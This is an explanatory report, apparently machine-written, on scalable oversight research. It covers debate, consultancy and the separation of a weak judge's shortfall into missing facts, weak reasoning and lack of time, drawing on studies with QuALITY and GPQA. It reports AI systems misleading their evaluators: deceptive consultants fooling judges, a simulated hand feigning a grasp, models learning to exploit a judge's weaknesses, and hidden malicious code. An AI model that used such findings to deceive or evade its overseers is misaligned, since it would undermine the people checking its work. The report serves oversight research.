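# Missing Facts, Weak Reasoning or Too Little Time: What Stand-ins for a Weak AI Overseer Reproduce

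## Why oversight experiments need a stand-in for a weak overseer

Scalable oversight is the study of methods that let a weaker overseer supervise a stronger AI system accurately. An overseer is the person or model whose judgement developers use to train a system or check its work. Language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, learn from much of this judgement through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank a model's answers, and developers fit a reward model to predict those judgements. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. People also judge answers after training, when they read them and decide whether to rely on them.

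All of this assumes that the person can tell a good answer from a bad one that looks good. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that when annotators cannot do this, RLHF rewards whatever they find convincing, and the model learns to sound truthful whether or not it is.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured how people fare when nobody tells them the right answer. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers instructed the assistant to argue for the right answer every time with some participants and for the wrong answer every time with others. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation went along with the reliable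 assistant 67% of the time and with the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded people 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, and Jones and colleagues describe the two as equally persuasive. They had chosen questions on which students scored about 47% unaided, so the result may not carry over to subjects that people understand well. But scalable oversight is mostly about questions on which a person's own judgment is little better than chance.

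### The missing answer key

Some superhuman systems need no human judge. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, gives the example of the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which probably plays moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good. Its developers could train it without anyone judging the moves, because a computer can work out who won the game and use that as the training signal. Cotra is concerned with "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving health advice, which have no such signal. If a language model understands illness better than people do, it is unclear how they can get it to give the best advice it can, or how they would know when it had.

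Oversight experiments are difficult because researchers score an overseer by comparing its verdicts with the right answers, and in the case that matters most nobody has those answers. Julian Michael, in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, gives the example of a long report on public policy or on a scientific experiment. Evaluators who do not follow the science cannot give useful feedback on the report, and researchers in the same position cannot tell whether a new oversight method has improved that feedback. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, identified a further obstacle in the lack of any system at the time that broadly exceeded human abilities. More capable systems reduce that obstacle, but researchers still lack the right answers.

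Cotra's way around this problem is called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than one group of people but worse than another, then look for a way for the less able group to reproduce the more able group's judgements. In one of Cotra's examples, people who cannot program try to supervise a model that writes short functions. In another, people who know very little economics or physics supervise long answers in those fields. In a third, the overseers of a translation model are fluent in only one of its two languages. In each case, the more able group can supply an answer key.

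Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into an experimental design with three parties. The experts have all the skill and knowledge that the task demands. The model has most of it but does not reliably use it in the way people want. The non-experts understand the task and make an honest effort, but they lack some crucial skill or knowledge and cannot do the task or check the model's work without help. They may not use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written, and the experts take part only at the end, when they grade the outcome. In a medical version, non-clinicians would try to get sound advice from a language model without consulting the medical literature, and clinicians would then grade the result.

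Michael reasons that if a method lifts non-experts to expert level, the same method might help experts reach reliable answers beyond expert level. This argument by analogy holds only to the extent that the novice's shortfall today resembles the expert's shortfall later. A person who has never opened a physics textbook and a physicist faced with a derivation that no human can follow are both weaker than the system they judge, but it is far from obvious that the same help would work for both.

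In their own first experiment, Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design in two ways. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and a test set with known answers replaced the experts. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also used known answers, and they replaced the non-experts with language models. When answers are graded against a test set, the researcher's main remaining choice is who will play the weak overseer. In an experiment, the overseer is the judge, who decides which answer is right or how good an output is. A stand-in is whoever or whatever fills this role in place of a human overseeing a superhuman system.

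### Debate, consultancy and direct answering

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a game for two AI systems and a judge. Both systems receive a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements. The judge then reads the exchange and decides who has won. Because one system's win is the other's loss, each has a reason to expose flaws in its opponent's case.

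In their example, two systems debate where to go on holiday, one answering Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would choose it. The system arguing for Alaska then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and its opponent replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left that it expects to change the judge's mind. The debaters pick out a single line of argument, and the judge needs to assess only the end of it rather than all the merits of both places.

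In direct answering, the judge sees the question and the two answers and gets no help from the stronger system. In the holiday example, the judge might well pick Bali without ever hearing about the passport. In consultancy, one system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. A consultant told to argue for Bali has no reason to mention passports, so they come up only if the judge thinks to ask.

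Researchers use direct answering, in which the judge works without the stronger system's help, as a baseline because a method that doesn't raise the judge's score above it hasn't helped. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, with a consultant that argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that an ordinary user deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy. The user's assistant is presumably right more than half the time, though. Kenton and colleagues suspect that forcing the consultant to be dishonest makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. A debate result without a direct-answering score therefore doesn't show whether the judge would have done just as well alone.

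Debate as an oversight method rests on the claim that, in a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Whether it holds depends largely on the judge, because exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it, as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) states.

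The mathematical case for debate makes strong assumptions about the judge. Irving and colleagues replace the human with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, H can settle only the questions q that it can compute, written H(q). If one system may supply an argument x for H to check, an answer stands if some argument passes, written ∃x H(q, x). If an opponent may then make any reply y, the answer stands only if some argument survives every possible reply, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). When the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the question's length, optimal play lets H decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Most computer scientists believe this class is far larger than what H could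 decide alone.

The judge in this argument is weak only because it can carry out too few steps. It makes no errors in the steps it does carry out. The experiment in the same paper used a judge that lacked information instead, an image classifier that saw only a few pixels from a handwritten digit. With six pixels, debate between two agents over what the image showed raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Work on debate thus began with a theorem about limited computation and an experiment on limited information, and later experiments have mixed the two limits.

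### Who plays the weak overseer

Researchers use four kinds of stand-in. The first is a judge who must answer questions about a story that only the debaters have read, as in the experiments by Michael and colleagues and in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The second is a smaller or older model that judges a more able one, as in the work of Kenton and colleagues. The third is a capable model instructed to act as if it knew or understood less. *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus* (2026) tests whether reasoning models keep to such roles, from kindergartener up to university teacher. The fourth is a person who lacks expertise or time. Bowman and colleagues set their participants specialised exam questions, and also gave them five minutes to answer questions on stories of about 5,000 words.

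People are the obvious choice of overseer for these experiments, since the worry is about human judgement, but they are slow and expensive. Michael and colleagues needed 19 people and took from February to August 2023 to collect 413 debates and consultancies. Khan and colleagues paid for more than a thousand hours of annotators' time. Kenton and colleagues used models in every role, making about 5 million model calls across nine tasks, and give lower cost and faster iteration as their reasons for leaving people out. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used both human and model judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, but analysed only 507 decisions by people, compared with more than 75,000 by models.

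Training adds to the need for a stand-in because it requires verdicts on a very large number of outputs. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, observe that developers typically collect human labels offline, which delays training. Irving and colleagues had foreseen the shortage of human verdicts and suggested training a model to predict them, with people judging some of the same debates as a check. An off-the-shelf smaller model is a looser substitute because it hasn't been trained to predict human verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used a weaker model as the judge during training, and notes as a limitation that the judge and the model it supervised had similar architectures and training data, whereas a human facing a superhuman system may fail in qualitatively different ways.

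Accuracy alone does not show why an overseer is weak. Suppose that three judges each get 60% of the same questions right. The first reasons well but lacks facts, because he has not seen the document that contains the answers. The second has the document but does not reason well enough to follow its argument. The third could work everything out in an hour but has only two minutes. A debater who quotes the decisive passage may give the first judge all the help he needs, but the second gains little because he already has the passage.

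There are hints of this in the published results. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat direct answering when the judge could not see the source article, but gave mixed results on tasks where nothing was hidden. Elasky and colleagues suspect that some of debate's gains in earlier studies came from showing the judge evidence rather than from better checking. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a protocol in which two models work step by step towards agreement beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but lost to it by 3.7% and 2.8% with stronger ones. Those figures come from one pair of models, but a researcher who had tried only the weakest judge would have recommended the wrong protocol for the others.

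Carro and colleagues had people and models judge debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% and GPT-5.2's from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The human judges started out knowing far less about the topics than the two models did, and they may also have differed from the models in how well they followed an argument and how closely they read it. We therefore can't conclude from this comparison that debate suits people better than models, or tell which of those weaknesses debate made up for.

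## How to tell missing facts from weak reasoning and lack of time

The simplest way to tell these weaknesses apart is to ask what would fix each one. A judge with a knowledge gap lacks facts that the judged system has, and documents can supply them. A judge with a time gap could reach the right verdict but has too little time or attention, so more hours would fix the problem. A judge with a reasoning gap has the facts and enough time but still cannot draw or check the inferences that the system can. The only remedies are for the judge to learn to reason better or for somebody to break the argument into steps that the judge can follow.

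We can write a judge's accuracy as A(I, R, T), where I is the information available to the judge, R is its reasoning ability, and T is its time and attention. A single accuracy figure doesn't show which of these inputs made it low. To find out, researchers have to change one input and hold the other two fixed.

### Giving back one missing thing

A restoration test separates these causes by giving the judge one missing thing and measuring how much accuracy returns. If I₀ is the information the judge starts with and I₁ adds the source document, supplying the facts raises accuracy by A(I₁, R₀, T₀) − A(I₀, R₀, T₀). Extending the time from T₀ to T₁ instead raises it by A(I₀, R₀, T₁) − A(I₀, R₀, T₀).

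| Who judges, and with what | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Novice, no source, short time | 55% |
| Novice, no source, more time | 62% |
| Novice, source, short time | 75% |
| Novice, source, more time | 84% |
| Expert, source, more time | 92% |

When time is short, the source raises the novice from 55% to 75%, a gain of 20 points. When time is plentiful, it raises her from 62% to 84%, a gain of 22. Extra time adds 7 points without the source and 9 with it, presumably because she then has something useful to read. Alone, the source adds 20 points and extra time adds 7, for a total of 27, but together they add 29. The other 2 points come from having both, and any way of dividing them is a convention. One common choice is to average each gain over the two orders, source first and time first, which attributes 21 points to facts and 8 to time.

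The order matters little here, but it can matter a lot. Imagine a second novice who has two minutes and whose source is 300 pages long. The source alone might raise her from 55% to 56%, extra time alone to 57%, and both together to 80%. The source then adds 1 point if she gets it before the extra time and 23 points if she gets it after. A researcher who gave her only the source would conclude that she had no knowledge gap.

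The remaining 8 points, between the first novice at 84% and the expert at 92%, can only provisionally be called the reasoning gap. Researchers cannot give a novice better reasoning the way they can give them a document, so they use a different person, who differs in other ways too. The expert may know background facts that the source does not explain. The extra time may also have been too short, and another hour might have raised the novice's score to 87%. An experimenter could get a better estimate of the reasoning gap by adding a textbook, extending the time until the novice's score stopped rising, and measuring the difference that remained. The 8 points the expert missed are harder to explain, because they could be mistakes by the expert or mistakes in the answer key, and there is no better judge to bring in for comparison.

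The same test can show what a protocol such as debate makes up for. Suppose debate lifts the novice from 55% to 74% when she has no source and little time, but only from 75% to 76% when she has the source. Most of its benefit then probably came from giving her facts she could have found in the source. If debate still added 6 points once she had both the source and plenty of time, that would be much better evidence that it helps with weak reasoning.

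### Facts that a judge cannot use

A document closes a knowledge gap only if the judge can use the information in it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In Shannon's information theory, the standard mathematical account of information, the messages reveal a great deal about the opponent's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are nearly useless to anyone else.

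Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to an observer. Let V be the set of prediction rules that the observer is able to use. Each rule f takes some evidence x, or no evidence (written ∅), and gives a probability to every possible answer y. The observer's remaining uncertainty about the answer Y after seeing the evidence X is H_V(Y | X), the lowest average value of −log f[x](y) that any rule in V achieves. Usable information is the drop in uncertainty that the evidence brings:

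I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If a question has two equally likely answers, an observer with no evidence can do no better than give each 50%, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. A plain-text message stating the answer removes that uncertainty, so it carries one bit of usable information. The same message in a cipher the observer cannot break carries none, because the observer still has to give each answer 50%. When V contains every possible rule, including the one that deciphers the message, the measure becomes Shannon's and both messages carry one bit.

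In A(I, R, T), the evidence X is part of I, while R and T determine which rules the judge can apply. The value of a document, such as the source in the invented example, therefore depends on who reads it and for how long.

Usable information also differs from Shannon's in that processing a message can increase it. Xu and colleagues show that decrypting a message does this, whereas in Shannon's theory no amount of work on a message can increase what it reveals. Similarly, an assistant who explains a proof line by line to a judge who already has it adds no facts, yet the judge may then be able to assess the proof. Debate has to achieve roughly this to help a judge with a reasoning gap. But debate is less reliable than decryption, because a debater arguing for the wrong answer will try to explain the proof badly, while a decryption algorithm returns the true message every time.

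In this theory, extra evidence never makes the observer worse off on average, because V is defined so that the observer can ignore it, but it can still hurt in single cases. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for individual examples, which is negative when a model would have predicted better by ignoring its input. Real judges often cannot tell when to ignore something, so giving back a document in a restoration test may lower their accuracy.

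### Where the gaps run together

Anyone who knows the rules of chess has every fact needed to work out whether White can force a win, but nobody has done it. Philosophers call an idealised reasoner logically omniscient if it knows everything that follows from what it knows. Such a reasoner would know the answer as soon as it learned the rules. As a judge, it could have a knowledge gap but never a reasoning gap or a time gap. For everyone else, the line between a missing fact and a missing inference depends on what other people have already worked out. Once a mathematician has proved a theorem, for example, an engineer can look it up as a fact instead of deriving it. An experimenter can likewise close a judge's reasoning gap by providing a document that states the theorem.

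Time can make up for a lack of skill on some problems. A patient twelve-year-old who knows no number theory can find that 9,991 is 97 times 103 by trying one divisor after another, but could spend a week on a quantum mechanics derivation and get nowhere. Given ten years, the child could become a physicist, so "enough time" needs a limit. A sensible limit is the point at which more work on the question stops raising the judge's score, well before the judge has time to retrain.

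In tests, extra time has helped some language models more than others. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, ran models on a large set of science questions at low and high "reasoning effort", a setting that limits how much text a model may generate before it answers. High effort raised GPT-5's score by about 3 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by only 0.35, even though Gemini was allowed more than ten times as much text. Gains were also larger on questions that involved mathematics than on those that did not.

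Li and colleagues then collected the 1,260 questions that either o3-mini or o4-mini had answered wrongly at low effort and correctly at high effort. On this subset, GPT-5's gain from high effort grew to about 12 points. They describe these questions as demanding complex reasoning, and human checkers attributed 90% of the wrong answers in a sample to insufficient reasoning rather than missing knowledge. But each model needed only more time to answer the questions it recovered, so under a restoration test, which is based on what fixes a failure, those failures count as time gaps. The checkers based their judgment on what went wrong in the answer. A designer who borrows a set of "reasoning" questions should find out which basis its makers used for the label.

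Expertise combines facts with trained inference, and Li and colleagues come close to running a restoration test on it. They had one model solve a question, used DeepSeek-R1 to extract the individual pieces of knowledge from its working, and gave those to another model along with the question. With these facts, ordinary models could do at least 10% better than versions of themselves that had extra reasoning training but not the facts. When both versions received the same facts, the reasoning-trained models did consistently better, so supplying the facts did not remove the reasoning gap.

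Their third finding complicates the distinction between missing facts and weak reasoning. Facts taken from a reasoning-trained model's working could improve the original model even when the original already knew them. It had failed to bring them to mind, much as a doctor may know that a drug causes dizziness and not think of it when a dizzy patient comes in. A restoration test would count this as a knowledge gap, because supplying the fact fixes it, although a quiz on that fact would have found nothing missing. A short list of the relevant facts will tend to overstate the knowledge gap, because someone has already decided what matters and the list is therefore also a hint about how to solve the problem. If the judge is given a whole book instead and has no time to find the right page, the test will tend to understate the gap.

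### Scientists outside their own field

One study of human scientists already includes two of the restorations, access to facts and more time. David Rein and colleagues created GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry to be "Google-proof". *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the human results. Experts who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Highly skilled non-experts answered 34% correctly, although they could search the web freely and spent over 30 minutes on average. They scored 31 points below the experts and only 9 above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

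The scores by discipline narrow down the explanation. *Agentic Reasoning* (2025) gives them for a larger version of GPQA with 546 questions.

| | Physicists | Chemists | Biologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics questions | 57.9% | 34.5% | 30.4% |
| Chemistry questions | 31.6% | 72.6% | 28.8% |
| Biology questions | 42.0% | 45.6% | 68.9% |

Each group was expert in one subject and novice in the other two. Chemists scored 72.6% on chemistry, where physicists and biologists scored around 30%, but chemists scored only 34.5% on physics. General intelligence and diligence cannot easily explain this pattern, because each group brought much the same amount of both to every subject but had trained in only one.

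We can't tell from the study what the training supplied. Some of it must be facts. A biologist with a search engine has access to nearly all of published chemistry, but finding the right page usually requires knowing what the effect is called. Some of it is practice in inference, such as seeing which of several reactions will dominate. The non-experts might also have closed some of the gap with five hours instead of thirty minutes. To separate these explanations, researchers could give non-experts the facts that an expert's solution relies on, as Li and colleagues did with models. If the non-experts' score rose from 34% to 60%, they had mostly lacked facts, but if it rose only to 40%, they had probably mostly lacked skill in inference.

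These results also can't show how much the web helped, because the reported score comes from people who had web access. Measuring the web's effect would take a matching score from non-experts without it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of AI models, asks for the details that such comparisons need. It requires developers who include human scores to state at least how long people had and what resources they could use. It also mentions incentives as a way to get people's best performance. Incentives matter because T includes attention as well as hours, and people who expect a bonus may get more done in thirty minutes than people who are eager to leave.

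GPQA's results also reflect a selection effect, because its questions were written so that a search would not answer them. The results show that such questions exist, but not that the web is of little use to a judge in general. The effect is much stronger in GPQA Diamond, the subset of 198 questions that developers commonly use to test models. Rein and colleagues kept a question in Diamond only if both expert checkers answered it correctly and most non-experts got it wrong. Experts outscore non-experts on Diamond because of how the questions were chosen, so the size of that difference can't be generalized to other questions.

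Diamond is still useful in oversight experiments because its questions have known answers and skilled outsiders mostly get them wrong. The best models now rarely get them wrong. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* puts GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, so experimenters who want a judge to catch mistakes will have to supply most of them. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) supplies flawed solutions to Diamond questions. It asked experts for errors subtle enough to convince a non-expert who had time to look up formulas and definitions online and check the arithmetic with a calculator. Where the experts succeeded, facts and time should not be enough to find the flaw, so the material is well suited to studying weak reasoning. Experimenters would still need to test whether the errors are that subtle, by giving non-experts web access and an unhurried hour to find them.

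### Which causes of bad feedback are curable

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) surveys what goes wrong in practice when developers train models on human judgements, and sorts the problems in a similar way. It marks them as "tractable" if better practice within RLHF could address them and "fundamental" if they call for a different method.

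The survey counts evaluators' limited time, attention and care as a tractable problem. Evaluators get bored, and those paid per example have a reason to cut corners. Better working conditions and quality checks would help, although the survey calls this a marginal case because people will always make some mistakes.

Casper and colleagues also consider partial observability, where the evaluator cannot see everything relevant, to be tractable. In their example, researchers trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object, and evaluators judged it from flat images. The hand learned to move between the object and the viewer, where it looked as if it was grasping. The solution is to show evaluators everything the system observes, though Casper and colleagues add that it may be hard to present all this in a form people can easily understand. As with the encrypted message, the evaluator may have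 the information and be unable to use it.

They class the difficulty of the task itself as fundamental because, they argue, human intelligence is limited and people can give poor feedback even with perfect information and extended time. This nearly matches the definition of a reasoning gap. Their main evidence is a study by Saunders and colleagues in which people reviewing a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time. The result is suggestive, but the reviewers may not have used the extra time. Unless the researchers recorded how long people spent and how hard they looked, we can't rule out that the time gap caused some of the missed errors.

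The survey's categories are less distinct than their labels imply. Casper and colleagues note under partial observability that a hurried evaluator may in effect not see information in front of her. They include under task difficulty cases where evaluators could find what they need through extensive research that is not feasible in practice, which this report would class as a knowledge gap or a time gap. "Fundamental" means only that RLHF cannot solve the problem. A debate that breaks an argument into checkable steps might solve it, so the label does not show which gap matters most in overseeing a superhuman system.

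Models can learn to mislead their evaluators, which is another fundamental problem that the survey lists and A(I, R, T) leaves out. If developers train a model to win a particular judge's approval, her accuracy can fall even though her information, reasoning and time stay the same. Restoration scores therefore hold for the system that the experimenter used, and all of them might change with a system that has learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

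### What is lost when ability is one number

Formal models of oversight often replace R, and sometimes I and T too, with a single measure of the judge's capability. The GPQA results suggest that such a measure can hide differences between subjects. *Search-o1* (2025) reports overall scores of 48.9% for the chemists and 39.9% for the physicists, which would make the chemists the better judges, but the physicists beat them by 23 points on physics questions.

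*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* contains a clear example of such a model. Its theory gives the judge a capability κ and an unaided accuracy f(κ), where f is an increasing function. If two advisers still disagree after a discussion, the judge picks the right side with a probability q that depends on κ and the transcript. This probability never falls as κ rises, and it is one half when κ is zero. The paper proves from these assumptions that, below some level of κ, letting the advisers work towards agreement serves the judge at least as well as debate, provided the advisers' confidence is a reasonable guide to whether they are right.

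Since f is increasing, two judges with the same unaided accuracy must have the same κ, and so must be equally likely to pick the right side after reading the same transcript. The theory therefore cannot represent the difference between a judge who lacks the source and one who has it but cannot follow it.

The paper's own experiments also suggest this. On 101 GPQA questions over which two stronger models disagreed, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B each scored 22.8% unaided. After a debate between the stronger models, GPT-4o-mini scored 69.2% and Gemma-3-4B 46.8%. On 72 questions from SuperGPQA, a broader set of graduate-level questions, the two judges again tied unaided, at 18.1%, but Gemma-3-4B did better after debate, scoring 46.2% to GPT-4o-mini's 41.7%. The second difference could be chance, but the first is probably too large for that. Unaided, both judges did no better than guessing, and judges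 with scores that low can still differ greatly in what they are able to follow. Unaided accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how much help a judge can use. The paper warns that denying a judge information is a poor proxy for giving it less ability, and κ does not distinguish between the two.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives a slightly more detailed model, in which oversight is a contest between a "Guard", who tries to catch bad behaviour, and a "Houdini", who tries to get away with it. Both players have Elo ratings, as in chess. The Guard wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)), where E_G is the Guard's rating and E_H is the Houdini's. Equal ratings give each side an even chance, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins about one time in eleven. Each player's rating depends on its general ability score, g. The rating is flat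 while g is too low for the player to be any good at the task, rises linearly above that threshold, and levels off once the player has mastered the task.

The slope of that line varies a good deal by task. In debate, where the judge is the Guard, the judge's rating rose with general ability on a set of questions about common misconceptions, while the debaters' ratings stayed level. On another set of questions, both were mostly flat. When the task was to spot malicious code hidden in a program, greater general ability raised the Houdinis' ratings a lot but the Guards' only a little.

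A single scale of this kind can be adequate for forecasting how successive generations of models will do, since newer models tend to both know more and reason better. It is much less useful for explaining a score. A flat line might mean that the judges already had all the ability that could help with the task, or that they lacked a fact that greater general ability would not supply. Giving the judge the source would raise her rating as a Guard but leave g unchanged, so the experimenter would have to fit a new line for judges who have the source, and another for judges who also have time to read it.

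## Hiding the source text from the judge

Researchers who create a knowledge gap by hiding a story from the judge usually take the story from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice comprehension questions about passages of roughly 5,000 words. The question writers had read the whole passage. Other people then tried to answer the questions, some with unlimited time and some with only 45 seconds to look through the text. Experimenters usually pick questions that most of the hurried readers got wrong and all the unhurried ones got right, so the answer is in the story but hard to find quickly.

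In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes this set-up as a substitute for sandwiching. Someone who has read the story plays the expert, and a "blind judge" plays the non-expert. Researchers don't need to hire specialists, because anybody can become an expert on a short story by reading it.

### How the experiment works

Michael and colleagues gave the judge a question about a story and two answers, the correct one and the wrong one that careful readers had most often named as the best decoy. The judge began by stating how likely she thought each answer was. The stories are old science fiction that she was unlikely to have read. In 91% of sessions the opening estimates lay between 45% and 55%, which confirms that the judges lacked the facts.

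The two debaters have read the story, and each must defend one of the answers. They write opening statements at the same time, using up to 750 characters, of which 250 may be quotations. The software highlights quotations so that the judge knows they are word for word. She can then ask questions or raise doubts, and she updates her estimate each time she replies. She decides when to stop.

The judge's score is S = log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability she finally gives to the correct answer and t is the number of times she chose to continue. A judge who stops at once with an estimate of 50% scores −1. If she continues twice and ends up 90% sure of one answer, she scores about −0.25 if she is right and −3.42 if she is wrong, so the score penalizes overconfidence heavily. It also includes a penalty for each round because debaters with unlimited rounds could end up quoting the whole story,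 leaving the judge with no knowledge gap.

Language models sometimes invent quotations, so Khan and colleagues, whose debaters were all models, used a tool to check them. The debater marks each quotation, and a program labels it as verified if exactly the same words appear in the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. The tool does not check whether a passage means what the debater claims, or whether the next sentence in the story contradicts it, so the opponent has to point out those problems.

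### From no benefit to a large one

The earliest debate experiments on QuALITY found no benefit, but they did not fully hide the story. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers in up to 500 characters and to support each argument with one to three extracts from the story. They then gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds to choose between the two answers, during which the workers could scroll through the story. Some tasks provided only the story, others added the extracts, and the rest added both the extracts and the arguments.

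With only the story, workers chose correctly between 62.5% and 70.2% of the time, depending on how the researchers had selected the wrong answer. The extracts raised this to between 72.3% and 74.0%. When workers also had the arguments, they scored between 67.7% and 71.7%, so the arguments added nothing and may have done slight harm. In a follow-up survey of 91 workers, nearly a quarter said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

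One possible explanation was that nobody had rebutted the bad arguments. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments and allowed five minutes per judgement, again with access to the story. The judges were the 16 best from a pilot group of 32, and they abstained about 7% of the time. They answered 74.8% of questions correctly with only the story and the extracts, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% with counter-arguments as well. None of these differences was statistically significant, although a study with so few judges could easily have missed a small effect in either direction.

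Michael and colleagues then hid the story completely. In debates between people, many of them members of a university debate team, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in consultancy. The researchers put the highest achievable score at about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had doubtful answers. Consultancy did worse mainly because human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. The researchers added consultancy partway through the project, when the mix of participants had changed, which weakens the comparison. The difference was also only just significant (p = 0.04).

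Debate had no such advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges in consultancy, where they were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). It also debated badly, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters.

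Khan and colleagues improved the models' debates by having GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and using a preference model to pick the most persuasive. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words. In the main test with people, 21 judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

| What the judge had | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and answers | 60% | 48% |
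| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The story itself | 89% or more | 92.5% |

The figure for humans who could read the story is an estimate from the annotators who originally tested QuALITY. The 60% figure comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, so the 28-point gain from debate is approximate.

In a restoration test, giving the model judge the story raised its accuracy by more than 44 points, so missing facts caused nearly all of its failure. Debate recovered about 60% of the accuracy lost by hiding the story, without showing it to the judge.

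Khan and colleagues also tested how debaters' persuasiveness affects the judge's accuracy. They built 20 debaters from four models, using different methods to improve their arguments, and gave each an Elo rating based on how often it convinced the judge in a tournament. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, because more persuasive debaters gained more from arguing for the correct answer. In consultancy, judges became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive. The debate result matters for oversight because developers can train a model to win debates without knowing the right answers.

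Human judges also did worse with two weaker debaters than with the strongest one. But they did similarly with both weaker debaters, even though model judges had rated the two 139 Elo points apart. This suggests that people and models find different things persuasive.

Part of debate's lead over consultancy with model judges came from a poor judge. Michael notes in his talk that Khan and colleagues' model judge accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used a judge trained to be better calibrated, and debate still beat consultancy by 9 points on both easy questions (82.5% to 73.5%) and hard ones (65.7% to 56.7%). The lead mostly disappeared when the judge read arguments from two consultants, one for each answer, who did not respond to each other (82.2% on easy questions and 62.0% on hard ones).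 Most of the gain therefore came from seeing arguments for both answers, and rebuttal added little except perhaps on hard questions.

GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 are several generations old, so all these model results are outdated as measures of what models can do. The finding that models lie unconvincingly is especially likely to be out of date. The design is still in use, for example in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025). Anyone who repeats it with a newer model as judge should first check how well that model answers without the story, because the stories are in the public domain and probably in the training data. A judge that remembers the plot has no knowledge gap. Khan and colleagues' judge scored 48% without the story, so it evidently did not remember enough to help.

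### Why the result changed

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why they found a benefit when Parrish and colleagues had not. Their judges could continue a debate for as long as they wanted, could ask questions, and could not skim the story. Later results count against the first two reasons. Khan and colleagues found that human judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than judges who read a finished transcript. In the same study, model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* also found no difference between debates of one and two turns.

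That leaves hiding the story from the judge as the most likely explanation. A judge who can't see the story relies entirely on the debaters. One who can search it for 90 seconds has a fair chance of finding the answer herself, so an argument helps her only if it includes something she would have missed.

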